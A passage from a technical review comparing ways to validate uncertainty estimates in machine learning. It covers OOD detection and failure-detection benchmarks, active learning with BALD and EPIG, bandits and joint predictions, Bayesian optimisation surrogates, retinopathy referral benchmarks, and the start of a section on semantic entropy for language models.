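| In-distribution 5 | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| OOD 1 | No correct class | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| OOD 2 | No correct class | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A is better at detection because it scores both OOD images above all five in-distribution images, which gives it an AUROC of 1. B scores the OOD image higher in only six of the ten pairs of OOD and in-distribution images, so its AUROC is 0.6.

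B does better on abstention. If the system passes the two most uncertain in-distribution images to a person, B sends both images that were classified wrongly, and the three remaining answers are all right. A sends images 2 and 5, which leaves one error among the three remaining answers.

Both rankings are correct. A developer looking for new classes to add to the classifier should use A, because B would first return two images of classes the classifier already has. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers on ordinary images should use B. The table doesn't show which method estimates epistemic uncertainty better. If images 4 and 5 are too blurred to identify, B's high scores reflect aleatoric uncertainty, but if more training data would correct the classifier's answers, the scores reflect epistemic uncertainty.

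B loses on detection only because it flags the classifier's mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) proposes leaving misclassified in-distribution images out of tests with new classes. In the example, both methods would then have an AUROC of 1. In one test of real networks on wildlife photographs, the maximum logit averaged over dropout passes ranked first of nine methods with the misclassified images included and eighth without them.

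*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) found a similar conflict between detecting OOD images and detecting errors. It compared ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with methods that need only one pass through a network. The models were trained on CIFAR-10, then tested on how well each method detected SVHN images and how well it distinguished wrong answers from right ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The paper calls the second ability calibration, but its measure depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether confidence matches accuracy.

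| Method | AUROC for SVHN | AUROC for errors on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training with feature density | 0.992 | 0.794 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.937 | 0.850 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.833 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.866 |
| DUQ | 0.843 | 0.773 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.663 | 0.673 |

Contrastive training ranks first on the SVHN test and fourth on the error test, and dropout's ranks are the reverse. The bottom two methods are the same on both tests.

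Postels and colleagues explain that features contain information unrelated to whether the answer is right, so an image can have unusual features and still be easy to classify. SNGP computes its uncertainty from its predictions rather than from its features. It was the only single-pass method that beat an ordinary network's entropy in three of their four tests of error detection, and it roughly tied in the fourth.

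That fourth test used simulated street scenes in which the sun gradually sank or the rain got heavier. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.467 for finding wrongly labelled pixels, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.854 for the ordinary network's entropy. The two networks labelled unaltered scenes about equally well, so a difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the gap.

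### Which shift the test contains

Even with the target fixed, the best score depends on where the OOD inputs lie. Tajwar and colleagues show this with two two-dimensional toy datasets. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier grows more confident away from its boundary, so the top class probability has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the other, the OOD points lie near the boundary, next to a few stray training points. There, the top class probability has an AUROC of 1 and the distance has an AUROC of 0.325. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate on in-distribution points, so the difference isn't due to poor training.

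Jaeger and colleagues tested a wider range of shifts on real images. They compared methods from research on OOD detection, misclassification, abstention and predictive uncertainty by how well each prevents a classifier's errors from going unnoticed. The shifts included corrupted images, new varieties of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) and entirely new classes.

Their metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. No method beat the top class probability across the whole range. With or without averaging over dropout passes, that probability was best or close to best on ordinary test sets and on every shift except new classes.

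The Mahalanobis method can rank above or below the top class probability, depending on whether a benchmark tests new classes or corrupted images. For transformers trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average error rate from 20.8% to 18.5% when the test added new classes from TinyImageNet, but raised it from 0.98% to 1.60% on corrupted images.

Averaging over plausible networks can still help, despite the simple baseline's success. For a convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, averaging over dropout passes lowered the error rate from 28.9% to 26.9% with the top class probability as the score. Replacing that score with mutual information, which measures how much the passes disagree, raised the error rate to 28.2%.

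Jaeger and colleagues also predicted that mutual information would do better on new classes and that expected entropy, the usual aleatoric measure, would do better on familiar images. Expected entropy generally did do better on familiar images, but mutual information had no consistent advantage under shift. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN, the AUROC was 0.904 for mutual information and 0.962 for expected entropy. For a CIFAR-100 network, mutual information did better, with 0.886 against 0.865. Each comparison used the same network and the same dropout passes, so only the formula differed. This is a problem for anyone who uses SVHN to validate epistemic estimates, because the supposedly aleatoric measure did better on the most common version of the test.

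### Accuracy inside the metric

Many metrics depend on a network's accuracy as well as the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that the AUROC for detecting errors can't be compared between networks, because networks make different errors and so each is scored on a different detection task.

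A network that makes more errors can get a better error-detection score. Suppose an uncertainty score separates a network's ten errors from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.80. A change in training then causes ten more errors, all with higher uncertainty than any right answer. The AUROC rises to about 0.90, although the network now makes twice as many errors. In the comparison by Postels and colleagues, the contrastive network was 94.5% accurate on clean images and the dropout network was 88.5% accurate, so some of the difference between their error-detection scores may come from the networks making different errors.

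Jaeger and colleagues found that the choice of metric reversed a published result. ConfidNet adds a module to a classifier that predicts how much probability the classifier gave to the correct class. On CIFAR-100, it detected errors better than the top class probability averaged over dropout passes, but the dropout network made fewer errors:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | Average error rate (AURC) |
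|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 0.889 | 7.27% |
| Top class probability with dropout | 75.5% | 0.875 | 6.70% |

The average error rate is the right metric for choosing a whole system, since avoiding an error helps a user as much as flagging it. But the metric can improve through better classification alone, even if the uncertainty estimates are no better. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced convolutional networks with transformers, the average error rate fell on most datasets because the transformers were more accurate, while the ability to rank errors stayed about the same.

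Ashukha and colleagues prefer the log-likelihood, measured after choosing the best temperature for each method. Without this step, a method can rank poorly merely because its probabilities are too extreme or too cautious. For example, giving each network in an ensemble a differently cropped or flipped copy of an ImageNet image worsened the ensemble's log-likelihood before temperature scaling but improved it afterward. Scaling also removed much of the advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks. However, the scaled log-likelihood correlated with accuracy at above 0.95, so it too is a poor measure of uncertainty separate from accuracy.

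These results are for familiar images. On corrupted images, Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles stayed better calibrated than a single network with temperature scaling, so a good temperature doesn't explain all of an ensemble's advantage.

### Outliers that resemble the test

Some methods train or tune on example OOD images, which helps most when the test images resemble those examples. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, outlier exposure had the highest AUROC on the near sets for CIFAR-100, at 0.883, against 0.811 for the maximum logit. On the far sets, it reached 0.814, below the 0.824 of the nearest-neighbour detector, which used no outliers. The outliers came from ImageNet classes and looked much like TinyImageNet, one of the two near test sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* removed shared classes, but the visual similarity still helped.

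Tuning a few settings has a smaller effect but can still change the order. ODIN beat the simple distance score of Tajwar and colleagues on 4 of the 16 pairs without OOD images for tuning, and on 8 with them. *OpenOOD v1.5* forbids tuning on the test images and supplies separate ones, which is much fairer. But for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the tuning images come from TinyImageNet, which is also a test set. Although the classes differ, methods with settings to tune may still have a slight advantage on that set.

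### Networks, random seeds and rounding

A detector can work well on one network and badly on another. Among detectors that need no retraining, ASH and ReAct ranked highest on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but both did much worse on transformers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that the training recipe also matters. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, training with RegMixup raised the near-OOD AUROC of the top class probability on ImageNet-200 from 0.833 to 0.841 but lowered that of ASH from 0.824 to 0.794. This widened the gap between them from about 0.01 to almost 0.05.

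Random seeds explain only the small differences between methods. Across three training runs on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis method averaged 0.842 on near sets with a standard deviation of 0.024, and ODIN averaged 0.829 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so three runs are too few to tell which is better. Seeds don't explain ASH's large deficit on CIFAR-10, because its standard deviation was only about 0.01. The benchmark's ImageNet results come from single runs, so small differences there are less reliable.

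Even numerical precision can change a ranking. When a network is very confident, a computer may round its top probability to exactly 1, so that many images tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened often with transformers at the standard 32-bit precision. On CIFAR-10, the top class probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.859 at 32 bits and 0.949 at 64 bits. The maximum logit scored 0.928, so it would have ranked above the top class probability at 32 bits but below it at 64.

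### Unequal computation

An ensemble of ten networks uses ten times as much computation per image as a single network. Ashukha and colleagues therefore counted the forward passes each method makes and measured how many independently trained networks would perform as well. Many methods needed dozens of passes to match an ensemble of only a few networks. Deep ensembles were generally the best when methods used the same amount of computation at test time.

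But some of an ensemble's advantage over a single pass comes from the extra computation. On ImageNet, one network run on several altered copies of an image performed almost as well as an ordinary deep ensemble with the same number of passes. Someone who compared the ensemble only with a single pass would attribute the whole gain to having several networks.

Methods that use the same amount of compute at test time can use different amounts in training. Snapshot ensembles save a network at several points during one long training run. They usually beat a related sampling method, mostly because each saved network received about three times as much training.

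Methods that need the least computation look better if speed counts. In tests by Postels and colleagues, SNGP took 0.44 milliseconds per image, while dropout with ten passes took 5.17. Dropout detected errors better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but a camera system with a strict time limit might be able to run only SNGP.

### Which disagreements would remain

Researchers could remove the disagreements caused by rounding, poorly chosen temperatures and tuning on outliers that resemble the test data without changing what any benchmark measures. More training runs would show which small differences are real. Checking OOD sets for objects from the training classes would also help, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this contamination can hide differences between methods. Researchers can separate uncertainty from accuracy by applying several scores to the same predictions, as in the comparison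 of mutual information with expected entropy.

Using the same network for every method makes a comparison fair, but the ranking may not hold on other networks. If ASH wins on a ResNet and loses on a transformer, both results are correct, and a benchmark should report both. Testing on one network would hide the ranking's dependence on the choice of network.

Even if every benchmark were run perfectly, benchmarks would still differ in their targets and shifts, and so could rank methods differently. The toy datasets have no labelling errors and the scores in the invented table have no random noise, yet the best method still changes. The same happens on real data, where Paplhám and colleagues found almost no correlation between rankings by OOD detection and rankings by regret under the logarithmic loss.

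Averaging the tests into one leaderboard wouldn't settle which method is better, because the winner would depend on how many tests of each kind were included. Suppose method A scores 1 on detection and 0.5 on abstention, while method B scores 0.6 and 1. With one test of each kind, B wins by 0.80 to 0.75. Adding a second detection test with the same results would make A win by 0.83 to 0.73.

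## Do decisions made with uncertainty estimates provide a better test?

People want uncertainty estimates in order to make better decisions, so we could judge an estimate by the decisions it improves. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the value of predicting an outcome $Y$ from an input $X$ in this way:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(X, Y, \bar\psi(X))] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(X, Y, \psi^*(X))]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\psi^*$ is the best policy for someone who knows how $Y$ depends on $X$, and $\bar\psi$ is the policy of someone who uses $X$ but treats $Y$ as independent of it. The value can't be negative, because no policy beats $\psi^*$. The value of acting on an approximate prediction can be negative, so acting on a bad uncertainty estimate can be worse than ignoring it.

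This test avoids the problem of missing ground truth because we can observe the results of decisions. If a hospital uses uncertainty estimates to choose which scans an expert should check, it can count the wrong diagnoses that remain.

However, some decisions don't depend on epistemic uncertainty. A bet on a single coin toss depends only on the probability of heads, which is 50% whether we know the coin is fair or think it is equally likely to be biased either way. Epistemic uncertainty matters when we can learn something before a later decision, or when one decision depends on several outcomes that share an unknown cause.

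### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a program scores each input in an unlabelled pool, a person labels the one with the highest score, and the model retrains with the new label. Choosing inputs by a good score should lead to higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random. BALD, the method of Houlsby and colleagues, uses mutual information as the score.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, object that BALD counts all information about the model, including information that is irrelevant to the predictions we want. Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

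$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label of the candidate $x$, and $y_*$ is the label of $x_*$, a random input of the kind whose labels we want to predict. The mutual information $I$ is the expected drop in the entropy of the prediction for $y_*$ once we know $y$. According to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), David MacKay introduced the idea in 1992 under another name.

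The two scores can disagree for a Gaussian process with kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2}$ and a noise variance of 1. Suppose we have one measurement at $x = 0.5$ and want predictions only at that point. We can measure next at $x = 0.5$ or $x = 10$. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that in this kind of regression the drop in entropy doesn't depend on the value we observe, so we can compute both scores in advance.

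| Next measurement | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.5$ | 0.29 bits | 0.08 bits |
| $x = 10$ | 0.50 bits | 0 |

BALD selects $x = 10$, although a label there gives no information about the function at 0.5. Its mutual information estimate is still correct, because the model has less information about the function at 10 than at 0.5. An OOD benchmark would reward the same high score. Active learning can therefore give a bad result when the epistemic estimate is good but the rule for using it is poor.

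Bickford Smith and colleagues proved that, with this kernel, if each set of measurements is larger and more distant than the last, the information they provide about the function can grow without limit while the information they provide about predictions between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

They then compared the scores on a two-dimensional classification task, over 100 runs of 50 labels each. With a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD did much worse than random choice because it kept picking extreme inputs. It also got worse as the pool grew, because a bigger pool drawn from the same distribution contains more extreme inputs.

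In another experiment, the task was to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG's advantage over BALD was especially large here. EPIG also did well when it drew its target inputs from the pool, without information about which digits mattered. On three smaller datasets, EPIG beat or matched BALD with both random forests and dropout networks.

Bickford Smith and colleagues changed the rule for choosing which examples to label and kept the type of model the same, so the differences in results came from the rule. A comparison of two uncertainty estimates should instead use the same rule for both and train the same final classifier on the examples chosen with each estimate. Otherwise a better classifier could be mistaken for a better estimate.

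### Exploring while earning rewards

In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees a situation, chooses one of several actions and observes the reward for that action only. For example, a shop shows a customer one of five products and learns whether the customer buys it. The learner has to balance earning rewards now against finding out which actions are good.

Thompson sampling uses the posterior to strike this balance. At each step, the learner draws one model from the posterior, takes the action that is best under that model, and updates the posterior with the result. When the best action differs among plausible models, the learner's choices vary, so it explores. The usual measure of failure is cumulative regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

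*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared many approximate posteriors on bandit problems made from real datasets. The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from random actions, with settings chosen in advance. The mean rank covers every version tested, and random choice came last with a mean rank of 51.

| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Mean rank |
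|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, exact posterior | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 13.9 |
| NeuralLinear | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 28.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 30.5 |
| Variational inference | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 39.8 |

NeuralLinear trains an ordinary network and puts an exact Bayesian linear regression on its last layer of features. The ordinary network in the third row always takes the action it predicts is best. It has no posterior, yet its mean rank was better than those of dropout and variational inference. Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of training alone often provided enough exploration, so low regret on such problems is weak evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well.

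*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* therefore introduced a problem that requires exploration, the *wheel bandit*. Each situation is a random point in a disc of radius 1. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except that outside a circle of radius $\delta$ one of them gives about 50, and which one depends on the quadrant. With $\delta = 0.95$, fewer than one point in ten lies outside the circle, so a learner can easily keep choosing the action that gives 1.2 and never discover the larger reward. NeuralLinear had almost ten times less regret than ordinary networks and methods built on them, including bootstrapped networks, which resemble a deep ensemble. Perhaps the bootstrapped networks all agreed on the action that gives 1.2.

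Even when exploration matters, the most accurate posterior doesn't always give the lowest regret. Riquelme and colleagues took a linear model with a known posterior and tried two approximations that ignore correlations between weights. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The first approximation keeps both variances at 1, while the second, the kind variational inference produces, shrinks them to 0.19. In simulations with 20 actions, the first explored far too much as the number of weights grew. The second had lower regret than the exact posterior, so ranking by regret would have favoured an overconfident approximation.

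Training time and tuning also affected the results. When Riquelme and colleagues applied variational inference to a linear model, the number of training steps mattered much more than the difference between the ideal approximation and the exact posterior. Tuning dropout on the Mushroom problem improved its mean rank from 30.5 to 20.3, ahead of the untuned NeuralLinear. Because they used dropout both in training and in choosing actions, they couldn't tell whether it helped by improving predictions or exploration.

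### Two coins and joint predictions

The usual uncertainty scores describe one input at a time, but exploration depends on how outcomes are related. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) illustrates this with a fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. Both have a 0.5 probability of heads on one toss, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other. Similarly, two doctors' labels for the same X-ray distinguish ambiguous images from clear ones.

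The prediction for a single toss is a *marginal* prediction, and the prediction for both tosses together is a *joint* prediction. Suppose we have ten tosses, choose a coin before each one, and get a point for each head. Using only the fair coin gives five points on average. A better plan is to toss the other coin first, then keep it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. This gives 7.25 points on average. The marginal predictions are the same for both coins, so we can't use them to choose which coin to toss first.

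Joint predictions can matter even without a chance to learn. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally likely types. The first type is almost certain to like film A and dislike film B, and the second type is the reverse. If the user's type is unknown, films A and B each have a 50% chance of pleasing the user, and films C and D each have a 62% chance. A service that picks the films with the highest individual chances will recommend C and D, but there is a more than 10% chance that the user likes neither. If it recommends A and B instead, the user will almost certainly like one.

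Wen and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward is lost by acting on a model's imperfect predictions. Suppose a decision's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $\tau$ labels, and let $d$ be the expected divergence, in nats, of the model's joint prediction for those labels from the exact Bayesian one. Acting on the model's prediction then earns an average reward at most $\sqrt{2d}$ below the best achievable average. If $d$ is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. However, a model with poor joint predictions might still lead to good decisions.

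Joint predictions also help with validation because we can score them with ordinary labels. Suppose the second coin lands heads twice. A forecaster who believed it was fair gave this a probability of 0.25, so the logarithmic loss is 2 bits. One who knew it had two identical sides gave it 0.5, so the loss is 1 bit. The proofs by Bengs and colleagues don't rule out scoring joint predictions this way, because they concern losses for one outcome at a time.

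The Neural Testbed applies such a score to small classification problems generated by random neural networks. Since the true label probabilities are known, Osband and colleagues could measure how far each method's predictions diverged from them, for single labels and for ten labels together.

| Method | Accuracy | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
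| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost equally well when predicting single labels. A deep ensemble is barely better than one network at predicting ten labels jointly, but adding a random prior function to each member helps a lot, mainly when training data are scarce. Langevin sampling, which draws weights from the posterior by adding noise to training steps, did best but needed far more computation. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) found that a small add-on network, the epinet, also improved joint predictions and needed less computation than ensembles.

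Osband and colleagues also ran Thompson sampling on bandit problems with 1,000 possible actions and 50 input features. Total regret after 50,000 steps correlated strongly with the joint loss on ten labels but not significantly with the loss on one. They left out Langevin sampling because it was too slow.

These results are good evidence that marginal scores can miss something that matters for decisions, but the tasks are small and artificial. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the testbed as a sanity check. The inputs have only two dimensions, and the tested networks are designed much like the network that generated the data.

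Wang and colleagues, whom Wen and colleagues cite as the main dissenters, found that joint likelihoods add little to marginal ones in practice. Both findings could be right. If ten test inputs are unrelated, the joint prediction is the product of ten marginal ones, so scoring it adds nothing. Random photographs are seldom closely related, while random points in two dimensions are often close together. A joint test on images may therefore need groups of inputs chosen to be related.

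### Searching for the best design

Bayesian optimisation searches for the input that maximises a function that is expensive to evaluate. The input might be the recipe for a material that absorbs spilled oil. A *surrogate* model predicts the function's value at every candidate input, with an uncertainty, and an *acquisition function* uses these predictions to choose which candidate to evaluate next. A common acquisition function is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best value so far, counting outcomes that fall short of it as zero.

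Suppose the best value so far is 0.5. A candidate with a predicted value of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. A second candidate, with a predicted value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, has an expected improvement of 0.20, so the optimiser would try it first. If the second candidate's standard deviation were 0.1, its expected improvement would be almost zero. Unlike an AUROC, expected improvement depends on the size of the uncertainty, but it also depends on the predicted value.

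*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared Gaussian processes with several kinds of neural surrogate and found that their ranking depended heavily on the problem. Neural networks did better than Gaussian processes at planning pest control, for example, but worse at setting up mobile phone towers. Among the methods for approximating the posterior of an ordinary-sized network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generally did best. Infinitely wide networks, which are Gaussian processes with a kernel derived from a network, did especially well on problems with many dimensions.

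Deep ensembles did surprisingly badly. With few training points, the separately trained networks ended up with similar weights, so the ensemble could become less uncertain when it had less data, which is a fault in an epistemic estimate. Ensembles improved greatly with more data, but standard problems in this field rarely go beyond about 600 evaluations. A benchmark that tests ensembles only after training them on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would miss this fault.

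Success is harder to interpret because it could come from better predicted values rather than better uncertainty. Li, Rudner and Wilson separated the two by building hybrids that took predicted values from one surrogate and uncertainty from another. In higher dimensions, the best hybrid combined predicted values from a neural network fitted with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and uncertainty from a Gaussian process, so the neural network's advantage came from its predictions, not its uncertainty. On the largest problem, with 6,320 dimensions, the infinitely wide network had better predicted values and better uncertainty than the usual Gaussian process.

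The hybrids are an imperfect control because a surrogate's uncertainty describes likely errors in its own predictions, and may be too large or too small for another model's. In low dimensions, the Gaussian process worked best when it supplied both the predictions and the uncertainty. The hybrids are still the most direct attempt in any of these tasks to measure how much the uncertainty itself contributes.

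### Referring patients to an expert

In selective prediction, a model abstains or passes a case to a person when its uncertainty is high. Two benchmarks test this on the detection of diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) introduced the first in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) extended it in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, adding a much larger network, more methods and a shift in disease severity.

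The network decides whether a photograph shows sight-threatening disease, meaning moderate or worse. The benchmark sends the photographs with the most uncertain predictions to an expert and scores the network on the rest. If the uncertainty is informative, the score should rise as more photographs go to the expert.

For the *country shift*, Band and colleagues trained on 35,126 images from the United States and tested on 2,929 from India, which were taken of different patients with different equipment. The AUROC here measures diagnosis. It is the probability that the network assigns a higher chance of disease to a diseased eye than to a healthy one.

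| Method | US images, no referral | Indian images, no referral | Indian images, 50% referred | Indian images, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.874 | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |
| Variational inference | 0.833 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 |

Without referral, all four methods had a higher AUROC on the Indian images than on the American ones, so a hospital that checked only this number would have seen no problem. But for three of the four, the AUROC on the Indian images fell as they referred more cases to the expert. Variational inference, the worst of the four on American images, was the best on Indian ones once it referred half of them.

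Band and colleagues conclude that, on the Indian images, referring cases by most methods' uncertainty was no better than referring them at random, but their accuracy figures don't fully support this. When the deep ensemble referred half of the images, its accuracy on the rest rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy can rise while AUROC falls because referral changes the mix of cases. Suppose 95 healthy and 5 diseased eyes remain, and the network confidently gives 3 of the diseased eyes the same low scores as the healthy ones. Its accuracy is 97%, but its AUROC is only 0.70. The falling AUROC is therefore still a warning about missed disease.

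For the *severity shift*, Band and colleagues trained models on images with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. They also measured how well each method's uncertainty detected the severe cases as OOD, so we can compare the two tests directly. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Method | AUROC for OOD detection | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% referred | Share of errors referred |
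|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 86.4% | 99.5% | 98% |
| Ordinary network | 0.440 | 74.4% | 93.2% | 87% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.568 | 74.5% | 89.8% | 80% |
| Ensemble with radial variational inference | 0.797 | 54.4% | 58.0% | 54% |

The ranking by referral exactly reverses the ranking by OOD detection. Dropout was the worst of the twelve methods at detection but the best at referral when half the images were referred, while the radial ensemble was the best at detection and the worst at referral. Severe disease looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, so a good network can recognise it with confidence. An OOD benchmark penalises that confidence even though the diagnoses are right.

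The tests agreed better on the country shift, where the three best detectors also had the three highest AUROCs for diagnosis after half the images were referred. But even the best detector scored only 0.524, so it barely distinguished Indian images from American ones.

Referral results are a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty in particular. Band and colleagues ranked images by predictive entropy because both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can cause wrong diagnoses. On American images, referring half of the cases raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 88.6% to 95.9%, even though that network has no epistemic estimate. Dropout gained slightly less, rising from 90.9% to 97.4%.

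Accuracy also affects the scores, as it does in the failure-detection metric of Jaeger and colleagues. Before any referral, the dropout network was 12 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network on severe cases. The share of errors referred partly corrects for this, but the two networks still made different errors. The severe cases also all have the same correct answer, so a network that always diagnosed sight-threatening disease would be 100% accurate on them.

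### How far do the results transfer?

A decision test evaluates an uncertainty estimate together with a model, a decision rule and a limit on referrals. In the country shift, the deep ensemble does better than variational inference if the hospital can't refer any cases, but worse if it can refer half of them. Band and colleagues also found that using some shifted images to choose settings greatly improved referral, so the result also depends on what data the developers had.

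The losses assigned to errors and reviews can change which cases should be referred, even when every probability is correct. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 100, a false alarm has a loss of 5, and an expert review, which always gives the right answer, has a loss of 4. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, diagnosing the disease without review has an expected loss of 2.5, which is lower than the loss from a review. For a patient with a 5% chance, diagnosing the disease is still better than ruling it out, but its expected loss is 4.75, so the patient should be referred. Ranking by entropy would refer the 50% patient first. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would therefore do badly on this task unless the referral rule took the losses into account.

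The benefit also depends on who receives the estimate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) considers prediction sets, which list the plausible labels for a case instead of choosing one. A decision maker who already knew the true probability of each label given the case's features would gain nothing from such a set. An experienced doctor may likewise gain less than a novice from the same estimate, so a small improvement in the doctor's decisions doesn't prove the estimate is poor.

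These objections matter more to a researcher who wants to claim that an estimate measures epistemic uncertainty in general than to someone with a particular task. A hospital, for example, needs to know how referral works with its own patients, experts and costs, so a test that copies those conditions is more relevant to it than a test of detecting house numbers.

The best evidence of transfer comes from the Neural Testbed. When Osband and colleagues changed the size or activation function of the networks that generated the data, the methods' rankings by joint loss and by bandit regret stayed much the same, while rankings by marginal loss sometimes reversed. But all these tasks were synthetic. On the more varied problems that Li, Rudner and Wilson studied, no surrogate was consistently best.

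Researchers could make decision tests more informative about epistemic uncertainty by extending the hybrid experiments to other tasks. For referral, they could keep one classifier's diagnoses fixed and compare choosing which cases to refer to an expert by mutual information, by expected entropy and at random. They could then use the same scores to choose which images to label, and train identical classifiers on the resulting labelled sets. A good epistemic estimate should be more helpful than an aleatoric one for choosing images to label, even if it is no better for choosing cases to refer.

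## How can uncertainty estimates for language models be validated?

Researchers usually know what an image classifier was trained on, so they can test it on a second dataset. Developers of large language models often don't publish the training text, which is so vast that almost any ordinary passage may resemble something in it. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have to construct out-of-distribution text. Their tests use controversial questions, and questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. High uncertainty isn't clearly right for such questions. For example, if a passage never mentions where someone was born, a good model can say with full confidence that the passage doesn't answer the question.

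Language models also differ from image classifiers in their outputs. CIFAR-10's labels are mutually exclusive, but a language model can word the same answer in several ways. If asked for the capital of France, it can write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris", and an entropy computed over exact wordings counts these as competing answers.

Most evaluations therefore use questions with known answers and measure, with the AUROC, how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. If each question has a single right answer, whether the model answers correctly is a target closer to epistemic uncertainty than which dataset an image came from. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses the regret under the logarithmic loss as the true epistemic uncertainty. With one right answer, this regret is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the model's probability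 for that answer.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known method designed for text is *semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from one model, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model usually makes this judgement.
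3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

The simplest version ignores the model's own probabilities and counts samples. Suppose we ask for the capital of Australia ten times, and seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

If all ten answers used different wordings, the entropy over wordings would be $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, even if they all meant Canberra.

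The grouping step can wrongly separate answers or wrongly combine them. When asked for the launch date of a television service, one model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as uncertain. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method, reports that the method grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" although the question depended on the difference. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their grouping model was right about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another.

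The largest early test was *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, questions from Google searches, and arithmetic word problems. Some of the questions normally come with a passage that contains the answer, but they withheld these passages because the models otherwise made too few mistakes to study. The table gives the average over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

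| Method | Source of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
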